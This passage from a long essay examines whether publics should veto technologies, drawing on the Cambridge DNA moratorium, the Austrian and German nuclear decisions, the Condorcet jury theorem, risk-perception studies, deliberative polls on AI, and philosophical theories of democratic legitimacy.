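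Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the university announced a public meeting about it in the classified section of a local newspaper, in a notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and in June 1976 a Boston Phoenix cover story alerted Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, to the dispute. Vellucci was a populist who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to relieve the parking shortage. According to Cambridge Day, he warned at the hearings he called that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. He also had more sensible questions, such as why anyone would do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

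The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less hazardous experiments could continue. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted until the following February.

The council also set up a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members. In a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, writing that the city had the problem only because scientists disagreed and that he was unlikely to find an expert without a fixed opinion. He appointed nine residents who did no biological research, including a nun, a nurse,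 a structural engineer, two physicians and a former mayor.

The board ran its inquiry somewhat like a trial. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations the next month in a unanimous vote, with even Vellucci in favor. The new law banned P4 work in the city and set up a committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. It also required those committees to include laboratory technicians and made safety training compulsory, according to the National Library of Medicine's note on the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*.

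The pause and the rules hindered local biologists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert of Harvard was so worried about delay that he carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. The city's health commissioner admitted that many local biologists felt severely handicapped. The pause itself set Harvard back less than its biologists feared, because its new laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time.

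Companies then came to Cambridge. When Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned it about the city's rules. But its scientific advisers wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and an executive argued that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while other towns' responses were still unpredictable. Another firm's experience supported this argument. When the Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules, 200 residents came to question it and the city began to consider a complete ban. The firm moved on to Boston, where it met more protests, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

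Biogen helped to restore the Cambridge law, which the city had repealed by accident in 1978. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1 to extend the rules to private companies. This time Vellucci voted against them, though he soon came to like the tax revenue. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, he told its chief executive that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in the city. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge, and nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research anywhere.

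Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry grow. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) gives one reason: a bank financing a factory cares less about the discovery behind it than about whether the building will still have its permits in ten years. This is plausible, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed similar rules, often with the industry's encouragement. But the universities were probably a stronger attraction, as Biogen's own documents suggest. California's industry also grew quickly in towns with looser rules, and some firms there chose their locations to avoid regulation. The evidence shows that Cambridge's refusal did not drive the industry away, but only suggests that it helped the industry grow.

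In 1976 Nobel laureates were on both sides of the dispute, and Cambridge paused some experiments for several months to find out more, then allowed them. The experiments turned out to be much safer than people feared, but that doesn't necessarily make the pause a mistake, because a precaution shouldn't be judged only by whether the accident happened.

### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that a public refusal can do serious harm. By 1978 Austria's utilities had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and put it to a referendum on November 5. About 50.5 percent of voters said no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office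 and won the next election. In December 1978 parliament banned generating electricity by nuclear fission, and in 1999 it put the ban into the constitution.

The owners never started the Zwentendorf reactor and lost around a billion euros in today's money. Utilities built a coal plant a few miles away, at Dürnrohr, which opened in the 1980s. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. Zwentendorf would have generated about 5 terawatt-hours a year, so as a rough estimate, replacing all of it with average coal power would have killed over 100 people a year. The real number was probably much lower, because Dürnrohr had good filters for its time and Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower.

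In return, Austrians avoided a small risk of a terrible accident and did not have to store the waste. Similar reactors in Germany ran for decades without a major accident, but voters could not have known that in 1978. Whether they chose badly depends on how much coal the reactor would have replaced and how much weight a small chance of disaster deserves.

Germany phased out nuclear power through legislation, without holding a referendum. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to the phase-out with the utilities in 2000, and a law followed in 2002. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension within days, and eight of Germany's 17 reactors never ran commercially again. A government-appointed ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear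 power within a decade, and that June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the remaining nine reactors by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 15, 2023.

The best-known estimate of the cost of closing German reactors after Fukushima comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly data on German power plants and a machine-learning model to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and then estimated how much extra pollution people had breathed and how many had died of it. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion a year. The version they published in 2022 gave a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.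 They concluded that the benefits of the closures, including a lower risk of accidents, were much smaller.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany has replaced its reactors with wind and solar power. Coal's share of German electricity did fall, from over 40 percent in 2010 to about a quarter in 2023. But the estimate already accounts for wind and solar, because it compares the actual Germany with a hypothetical one that had the same wind and solar power and also kept its reactors, where coal's share would have fallen faster.

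A better reply is that keeping the reactors might have weakened public support for wind and solar power. The coalition that agreed on the phase-out also introduced generous subsidies for renewable energy in 2000, and many voters supported the two policies as a package. If so, the estimate is too high. Nobody can measure that effect well, though it would have to be large to cancel out the deaths, especially in the first years after 2011.

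Others object to how the economists weighed accidents. Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge cost gives a modest number, which may not capture the harm of evacuating a region, as Japan had to do with more than 150,000 people. That concern is reasonable, but the deaths from coal are also real, even though they are estimated statistically and no doctor can say which patients died because of the closures. On the evidence so far, closing working reactors before coal plants looks like a serious mistake.

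Germany's nuclear phase-out is a poor example of a public refusing a technology because it was unfamiliar. Germans had lived with nuclear power for half a century by 2011, and Chancellor Merkel has a doctorate in quantum chemistry. Public support for the policy also did not last. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 percent of Germans thought it was wrong to close the last reactors and 34 percent thought it was right.

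Several governments have since changed course. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that required the country to give up nuclear power. That August the Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017. In Japan, the governor of Niigata agreed to the restart of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and its operator started a reactor there in January 2026. The same month Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit a serious strategic mistake, but by then demolition of its nuclear plants was well under way.

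Taiwan's voters were keener on nuclear power than its government. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and three months later about 74 percent of those voting in a referendum supported restarting it, subject to safety checks. The referendum failed because the law required yes votes from at least a quarter of the electorate, and too few people voted yes.

The original refusals may have been reasonable even though they were later reversed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas expensive and climate change has become a more urgent concern, so a policy that made sense in 2003 might not make sense now. These reversals show that a refusal can end if the technology can still be restarted.

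### Why the cases do not give an error rate

Of these refusals, Germany's seems to have done the most harm, while Congress's decision to stop funding the SST looks wise. Cambridge's pause also looks wise, or at least not very harmful. The Austrian vote, the later decades of the overland ban, and the rejection of the National Data Center remain disputed. This mixed record is enough to undermine the third premise, because the technology a public refuses is sometimes more like Concorde than like the first airplanes.

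Four cases are too few to estimate how often the public gets it wrong. If the SST, Cambridge, Austria and Germany were a random sample of refusals, and only Germany's was a mistake, the error rate in the sample would be 25 percent, but the standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 percent to 81 percent. If Austria's vote was also a mistake, the interval would run from about 7 percent to 93 percent, so the public could be almost always right or almost always wrong.

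The cases are not a random sample either. Nobody has a complete list of the times a public could have refused a technology, including the many times it accepted one without objection. Refusals also influence one another. Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power in many countries at once, so counting each country separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Even the number of cases is debatable, because the SST could count as one refusal or two.

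Even if the public wrongly refused one technology in four, that rate would also mean little unless it were compared with how often the people who would decide instead wrongly approve one. British and French ministers, for example, approved Concorde with plenty of expert advice, and the Surgeon General's committee let leaded gasoline back on sale. The comparison would also have to account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

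## Whether non-experts judge new technologies well enough

The known refusals are too few to show how often the public errs about technology. But the fourth premise of the argument from history is also that people make these errors because they lack expertise, and there is more direct evidence on that. Psychologists have compared lay and expert judgments of risk since the 1970s, and researchers have recently measured how people's opinions of AI change when they study it.

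### The case from ignorance

Most people know little about the technologies they might have to vote on. In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gave 319 Americans multiple-choice questions about AI. Forty percent knew how AI models learn, and only 12 percent knew what kind of data large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use. Voters also have little reason to learn more. Someone who spends a month studying reactor design before a referendum will almost certainly not change the result.

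In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that ignorant voting violates other people's rights. He begins with a criminal trial in which the jurors ignore the evidence and convict the defendant. Enforcing their verdict would be unjust, he thinks, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. Similarly, a doctor who lets a witch doctor choose the prescription has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be right. Brennan concludes that nobody may forcibly take away people's life, liberty or property, or significantly alter their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Governments make decisions with these effects all the time, and voters choose governments, so he applies this "competence principle" to voters too.

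Brennan writes about elections, but his argument applies at least as well to a public veto. Suppose a country votes down a gene therapy because most voters believe a false rumor that it causes infertility. Patients whom the therapy would have saved will die, and they could not opt out of the result. According to Brennan, people have a basic right to decide for themselves but not for others, and these voters decided for the patients without checking the rumor.

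His remedy is to restrict voting to people who can demonstrate competence. He concedes that this would also be somewhat unjust, because people can reasonably object to any way of distributing power, but he thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

The jury is an odd model for that remedy, because jurors are laypeople who become competent to decide a murder case by listening to pathologists whom both sides question. The nine residents who reviewed gene splicing in Cambridge worked in much the same way. So the competence principle does not require experts to make the decision. It is a strong objection to a snap referendum but a much weaker one to a citizen panel that has heard the evidence. As Brennan says, the principle also applies to officials, so a minister who approves an airliner without reading the cost estimates violates it.

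### When many heads are better than few

Hélène Landemore, a designer of citizen panels, gives the best-known reply in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She argues that a large and varied group can decide better than a few experts, even if each expert knows more than anyone in the group. She relies partly on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each voter has a 55 percent chance of getting it, independently of the others. With three voters, all three are right 16.6 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55), and exactly two are right 40.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45). A majority is therefore right 57.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. In general, if *n* is odd and each voter is right with probability *p*, the majority's chance is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k*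 (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over all *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The chance climbs quickly as the group grows:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

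A single expert who is right 80 percent of the time does worse than the 101 voters in the middle column. Five such experts deciding by majority are right 94 percent of the time, which is better than the 101 voters but worse than the 1,001.

The last column is a problem for supporters of democracy, because if voters are even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding enough of them makes a mistake almost certain. The theorem does not determine which column describes the public, so a defender of the fourth premise can accept the theorem and place voters in the last column.

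The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, and they don't. Suppose the news about a technology has a 60 percent chance of being accurate, in which case each voter is right 65 percent of the time, and a 40 percent chance of being misleading, in which case each is right 40 percent of the time. The average voter is still right 55 percent of the time. But a majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 60 percent of the time, and a majority of a million would do no better, because the majority is nearly always right when the news is accurate and nearly always wrong when it isn't. The problem would be hard to spot by comparing individual voters, since two chosen at random would agree 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent if they were independent.

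News about danger misleads people in the same direction. In a 1979 study of two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Fear can spread just as widely. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. If Americans had voted on nuclear power that April, their votes would have been far from independent.

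Experts share sources too. For about four decades, much of the American research on the health effects of leaded gasoline came from a laboratory that the lead and car industries funded. A panel of ten scientists who have all read the same studies may be little more reliable than a single scientist.

Landemore puts more weight on differences in how people think. She draws on a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual problem solvers, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. But the model assumes that whenever the group is stuck, somebody in it can find an improvement, and that everyone will recognize it as an improvement. The result depends heavily on the first assumption, and the second often fails in disputes over technology, where people disagree about what a better outcome would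 be.

Still, laypeople sometimes know things that experts miss. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive cesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep. Scientists expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which trap cesium, while the hills had acid, peaty soils that let it pass back into the grass. Farmers could have told them about the land, and correctly warned that hill sheep would not thrive in the fenced plots the scientists wanted to use for an experiment.

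Landemore also cites a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, drew up principles for a chatbot from the views of about 1,000 Americans. In some areas, a model trained on those principles gave less biased answers than one trained on principles Anthropic had written. This is some evidence that the public can improve a technology, though it is little help in judging whether the public would know when to refuse one.

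### How laypeople and experts rank risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear reactors, tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk they accept. For activities such as skiing, hunting and flying, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he estimated from what people spent or earned. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from ones imposed on them. Later researchers found that this figure depended heavily on his assumptions. Like arguments from what people buy, his method also treats behavior as a sign of acceptance, even though someone who lives next to a chemical plant may have had nowhere else to live.

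Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly. In a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses considered 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. Some rated the risks, others rated the benefits, and all said how safe each one should be. The participants thought many were currently too dangerous, so society's tolerance of a risk did not mean that people found it acceptable. But like Starr, the researchers found a double standard, with people willing to accept more risk if they could choose or control it, or if it was familiar.

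Slovic and his colleagues then gave the list to students, to members of a business and community club, and to 15 professional risk assessors. Slovic published the rankings in *Science* in 1987. Some of them were:

| Rank by risk (1 = riskiest of 30) | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
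| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

All four groups ranked the risk of commercial aviation nearly the same, so by then the public was no more afraid of airliners than the experts were. The groups disagreed most about nuclear power. The lay groups also differed from each other on it, with the club members closer to the experts than the other two were.

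The experts mostly ranked risks by how many people each one kills in a year. The correlation between their ratings and the annual death tolls was 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, even though they gave it the lowest figure when the researchers asked them to estimate deaths in an average year. Their rating therefore can't be explained by an overestimate of how many people nuclear power usually kills.

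Slovic found that lay ratings of risk reflected more than deaths in an average year. They followed two clusters of characteristics. One, which he called dread, includes whether a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The other is how new and poorly understood the hazard is. People wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored high on dread. A person may reasonably care about these things, for example by objecting more to an imposed risk than to a chosen one, or by minding a disaster that wipes out one town more than the same number of deaths scattered across a country.

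Other differences were factual mistakes that values can't explain. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes.

Many fears mix values with factual beliefs. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in an especially disastrous year, more than a quarter of the laypeople guessed 100,000 or more. Their aversion to disasters reflects their values, but the death toll is a factual question, and those guesses were probably much too high. Similarly, someone who dreads radiation because they believe its effects pass to unborn generations may dread it less after learning that studies of the children of Hiroshima and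 Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in inherited disease.

These studies were small, and 15 risk assessors cannot represent all experts. They also don't show that knowledge makes people less worried about technology in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that those who knew more about AI were more in favor of regulating it, as were those with more education. When people chose between proposed sets of rules, the ones that put safety ahead of innovation won by an average of 12 percentage points. An elite group with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs leaned the same way, but less strongly. Wanting regulation is very different from wanting a veto, but the result still counts against the idea that caution about AI comes from ignorance.

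### What happens when people study the question

A deliberative poll tests more directly whether ignorance is the problem. Organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions, which shows whether opinions would have shifted anyway.

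Meta has run several deliberative polls on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in the control groups. After deliberation, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4.1 to 8.8 percentage points higher, depending on the country. Participants also became more aware of AI's flaws. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

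Counting later forums, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports results for ten samples in nine countries. Views of AI's impact became more positive in every one, by anything from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. The most recent of these forums, in November 2025, asked the 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees:

| Share of participants who | Before | After |
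|---|---|---|
| Thought AI had a positive impact on their lives | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Opposed glasses that decide by themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Opposed having no rules for using the glasses in public | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| Knew what kind of data large language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

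After studying the glasses, participants felt more positive about AI in general but more opposed to automatic recording, the most intrusive way of using it. If resistance came mainly from ignorance, studying the glasses should have reduced it. Most of the new opponents seem to have been undecided before, since the share who answered "don't know" fell from 13.3 to 3.9 percent, while support fell by only 2.2 points.

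The last two rows of the table show that participants picked up vocabulary, but hardly any of them learned what goes into the systems. After deliberating, a panel would still need engineers to judge whether a particular safety mechanism would work.

Opinion had also changed a great deal between the forums. In 2023, 49.8 percent of the American participants viewed AI's impact positively before deliberating, compared with 47.2 percent after deliberating in 2025. The samples were different, but whatever happened in those two years seems to have affected opinion at least as much as the forum did.

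Several things weaken this evidence. Meta has a stake in the results because it sells AI glasses, though an outside committee vetted the briefing materials. The published results for 2025 do not show how the control group's opinions changed. In 2023 only about a third of people in the initial survey were interested in taking part, and about 39 percent of those invited turned up. The researchers weighted the sample to match each country's population by age, gender and education, but that cannot correct for participants being more interested in chatbots than the general public. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, adds that deliberative polls only survey people's views and don't let them write proposals. This limit matters for a veto because participants in the glasses forum rated proposals about how the glasses should work and who should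 make the rules, but not whether companies should sell them at all.

A Norwegian poll had no such sponsor problem and gives some support to the fourth premise. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people about using AI to help decide where refugees should live, who should get help finding work, and which prisoners should get parole. In the experiment, which had a control group, participants became more supportive once they knew more about these uses.

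But what people learn depends on who teaches them. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a talk at Harvard that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

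The audience had chosen to come, Soares is one of the two authors, and there was no control group, so these figures do not describe the public. They are still a useful warning. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's after about an hour with one advocate. Anyone who wanted to sway a public veto would have good reason to fight over who writes the briefing materials.

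Discussion also makes votes less independent, which by Condorcet's reasoning should make a group less reliable unless the discussion makes its members better informed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions shift in deliberation, found that support voiced in a discussion predicted how the group's views would move, and that the link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well. Novel arguments had no such effect. This is some evidence that people respond to reasons and not just to each other's opinions, though a well-argued case can still be wrong.

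Citizens' assemblies go further than deliberative polls, since members work together for days and write their own recommendations. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered a survey, 177 were willing to give up four days, and 40 took part. The volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-leaning than the other respondents. The organizers partly corrected for this when they drew the final group. The 40 members chose their own priorities and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They wanted limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own but also praised its "immense potential".

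Smaller panels elsewhere have taken similar positions. An Irish jury of 24 people called AI in healthcare "a defining opportunity for Ireland" and asked for strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 residents spent about 40 hours in the spring of 2026 drafting guidelines for the county's use of AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India. They were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if, for example, the agent had to get approval before acting.

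Judging by this evidence, the public doesn't seem to reject technology by reflex. But the organizers mostly asked how to use AI, and people who want nothing to do with it may be less likely to spend a weekend discussing it. It is much less certain how such a panel would handle a real veto, with companies and campaigners lobbying its members.

### What will happen and what is worth risking

Suppose one power source kills 100 people every year. Another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. On average, both kill 100 people a year. Experts can judge far better than voters whether the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But even if everyone agreed on the numbers, that would not settle which power source a country should prefer.

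Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work on AI between citizens' assemblies and specialists. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, while specialists should diagnose technical failures, which takes speed and detailed knowledge. Emergencies need both groups, so Xiyue suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do, and later review whether officials kept to those limits.

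The experts' advantage on questions of fact also varies. It is large when they have plenty of data, as with the strength of a turbine blade or the side effects of a drug that thousands of people have taken. It is smaller for something nobody has built yet. Some scientists wrongly dismissed flight, for example. It is smallest for effects on society. In a roughly two-decade study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that they often did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Someone who can explain exactly how a chatbot works may be no better than a schoolteacher at predicting its effect on schools.

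Experts also make value judgments when they choose how to measure risk. Slovic illustrates this with American coal mining, which became safer between 1950 and 1970 as measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per thousand miners. Both figures are correct, and a miner and a mine owner might choose different measures.

The sonic boom tests in Oklahoma City show that the two kinds of question can be separated. Engineers could use instruments to determine whether the booms had damaged homes, but not whether eight booms a day were too much to put up with for faster flights. A referendum would have combined the two questions, because a no vote based on imaginary cracks in the ceiling would have counted the same as one based on the noise.

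## Whether a mistaken refusal can still be legitimate

Even a well-informed public will sometimes refuse a technology it should have accepted. The fifth premise of the argument from history is that only those likely to decide well may decide, and it would therefore deny a veto to a public that makes such mistakes. But people abide by many decisions they think are mistaken, such as a jury's verdict or a tax they voted against, and philosophers have offered several explanations of why they should.

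Suppose that in 1904 the United States holds a national vote on whether to ban powered flight. The Wrights have flown in public, and voters have spent months listening to them, to skeptics such as Simon Newcomb, and to people who fear wreckage falling on their homes. Every adult can vote, unlike in the real elections that year, when most states excluded women and the South kept most Black citizens from the polls. The ban wins with 55 percent, and Congress can repeal it at any time. It turns out to be a terrible mistake that deprives Americans of 30 years of aviation and prevents little harm.

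*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) distinguishes authority, the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands, from legitimacy, the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those commands because of the process that produced them. If the vote has authority, Orville Wright has a duty to stay on the ground. If it has legitimacy, a sheriff may lock up his airplane if he doesn't. The two usually go together, so "legitimate" covers both here unless the difference matters.

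Both questions are separate from whether the ban is popular. The philosophers want to know whether people would have reason to obey it even if they resented it. Sociologists often call a government legitimate if the people under it widely believe that it rules rightfully, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses the word that way. In that sense, the ban could lose its legitimacy by 1930 just because people had come to resent it.

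### Consent

On the traditional consent account, a government has authority over people only if they have voluntarily and knowingly agreed to it. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, added that people who agree to form a political society also agree to abide by its majority. If Orville Wright accepted American government on those terms, he accepted that he would lose some votes, so the ban binds him even if it is foolish.

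The main objection is that hardly anyone has agreed to anything of the kind. Locke thought that people consent tacitly by enjoying a government's benefits, even by traveling on its roads. On that view, Wright consented whenever he rode a bicycle through Dayton. Estlund points out that people could then consent without realizing it, although the purpose of requiring consent is to let them decide whether to come under an authority. In 1748, David Hume made a related objection, comparing a poor man who stays in his country to a passenger who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Anyone who infers from people's use of today's internet that they asked for it makes much the same mistake as Locke.

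Estlund (2009) writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that without tacit consent, the consent account leads to philosophical anarchism, the view that no state's decisions have any claim to obedience. The ban then wouldn't bind Wright, but it wouldn't have bound him even if it had been wise. An opponent of public vetoes who relied on consent would also have to accept that the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which opened the sky to aircraft, didn't bind a farmer who had never agreed to let airplanes cross his land.

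To repair consent theory, Estlund suggests that some refusals are void, just as consent theorists already treat some consent as void, such as a yes at gunpoint. Suppose Ann has helped Ben a great deal lately and now needs him to help clean her garage under her direction. If it would be wrong for Ben to refuse, Estlund thinks, he has a duty to do as she asks, just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this "normative consent". It doesn't permit Ann to force Ben to help, or to take his car if he wrongly refuses to lend it.

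The idea of consent that nobody gave is useful, even if it may not count as consent. It lets us ask whether it would have been wrong for people in 1904 to refuse to live by the results of fair votes, which depends on what is good about voting. This is a better question than what those people agreed to, which we have no hope of answering.

### Fair procedure

One answer is that voting treats people as equals when they disagree. Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) bases democracy's authority on a principle of public equality, which requires a society to treat its members as equals in ways they can all see. A society does this by giving everyone an equal say in making laws, protecting liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and guaranteeing an economic minimum. Within that framework, a democratic decision has authority even if it is seriously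 unjust.

The 1904 ban is therefore legitimate. Everyone had an equal say, and going without airplanes did not mark anyone as inferior. If the Wrights flew anyway because they knew better, they would in effect be counting their own votes more heavily than their neighbors'.

In Christiano's view, a democracy loses its authority when it knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, or when a sizable group almost never gets its way in votes. The amount of damage a law does is a separate matter. Christiano thinks a court could rightly overturn a law that stopped a single innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. So the flight ban would stand even though it deprived the country of an industry, but a law that kept only Orville Wright from voting in November 1904 would not. Would-be aviators are not a persistent minority merely because they lost this vote, since they may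 well win the next one, on tariffs or railroads. They might have a better case under another right. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) notes that Christiano also derives a freedom of private pursuits from public equality, though flying is not entirely private, because the machine can fall on other people.

Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, the government could flip a coin instead of holding a vote. A coin flip treats everyone equally, since nobody can influence the result, and it costs less than an election. But hardly anyone would feel bound to give up flying because a coin came up tails. Estlund suggests that people want a vote because they expect one another's views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

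Christiano can reply that public equality requires an equal say, not just an equal chance. People have an interest in having others respect their judgment and in correcting for other people's biases, and a coin toss serves neither interest. This is a good reply as long as the voters' judgments deserve some respect. If their judgments were no more accurate than a coin toss, it would be hard to explain why anyone should defer to the result of the vote.

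### Good results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential account on which results decide whether an authority is legitimate. He called it the service conception, because it holds that an authority's job is to help people act on reasons that already apply to them. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel 2012) explains its two parts. First, an authority should base its directives on those reasons, as an arbitrator settles a dispute on its merits. Second, it normally has authority over people if they are likely to comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, drivers should obey speed limits if this makes their driving safer and more efficient than choosing their own speed on each stretch of road would. Raz applied the same test to democracy, writing that it depends for its legitimacy "on its ability to deliver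 sound decisions".

Of the four accounts, only this one makes authority depend on results, as the argument from history requires. Even on this account, the 1904 ban alone does not show that the public lacks authority. Suppose a typical citizen judges dangerous machines correctly 60 percent of the time on their own, but would be right 75 percent of the time by following national votes. That citizen should follow the votes, including the quarter that are mistaken, because checking each result against their own judgment would make them right only 60 percent of the time again. Defenders of the argument have to show that the public's refusals are mistaken too often, and there are too few known refusals to show that.

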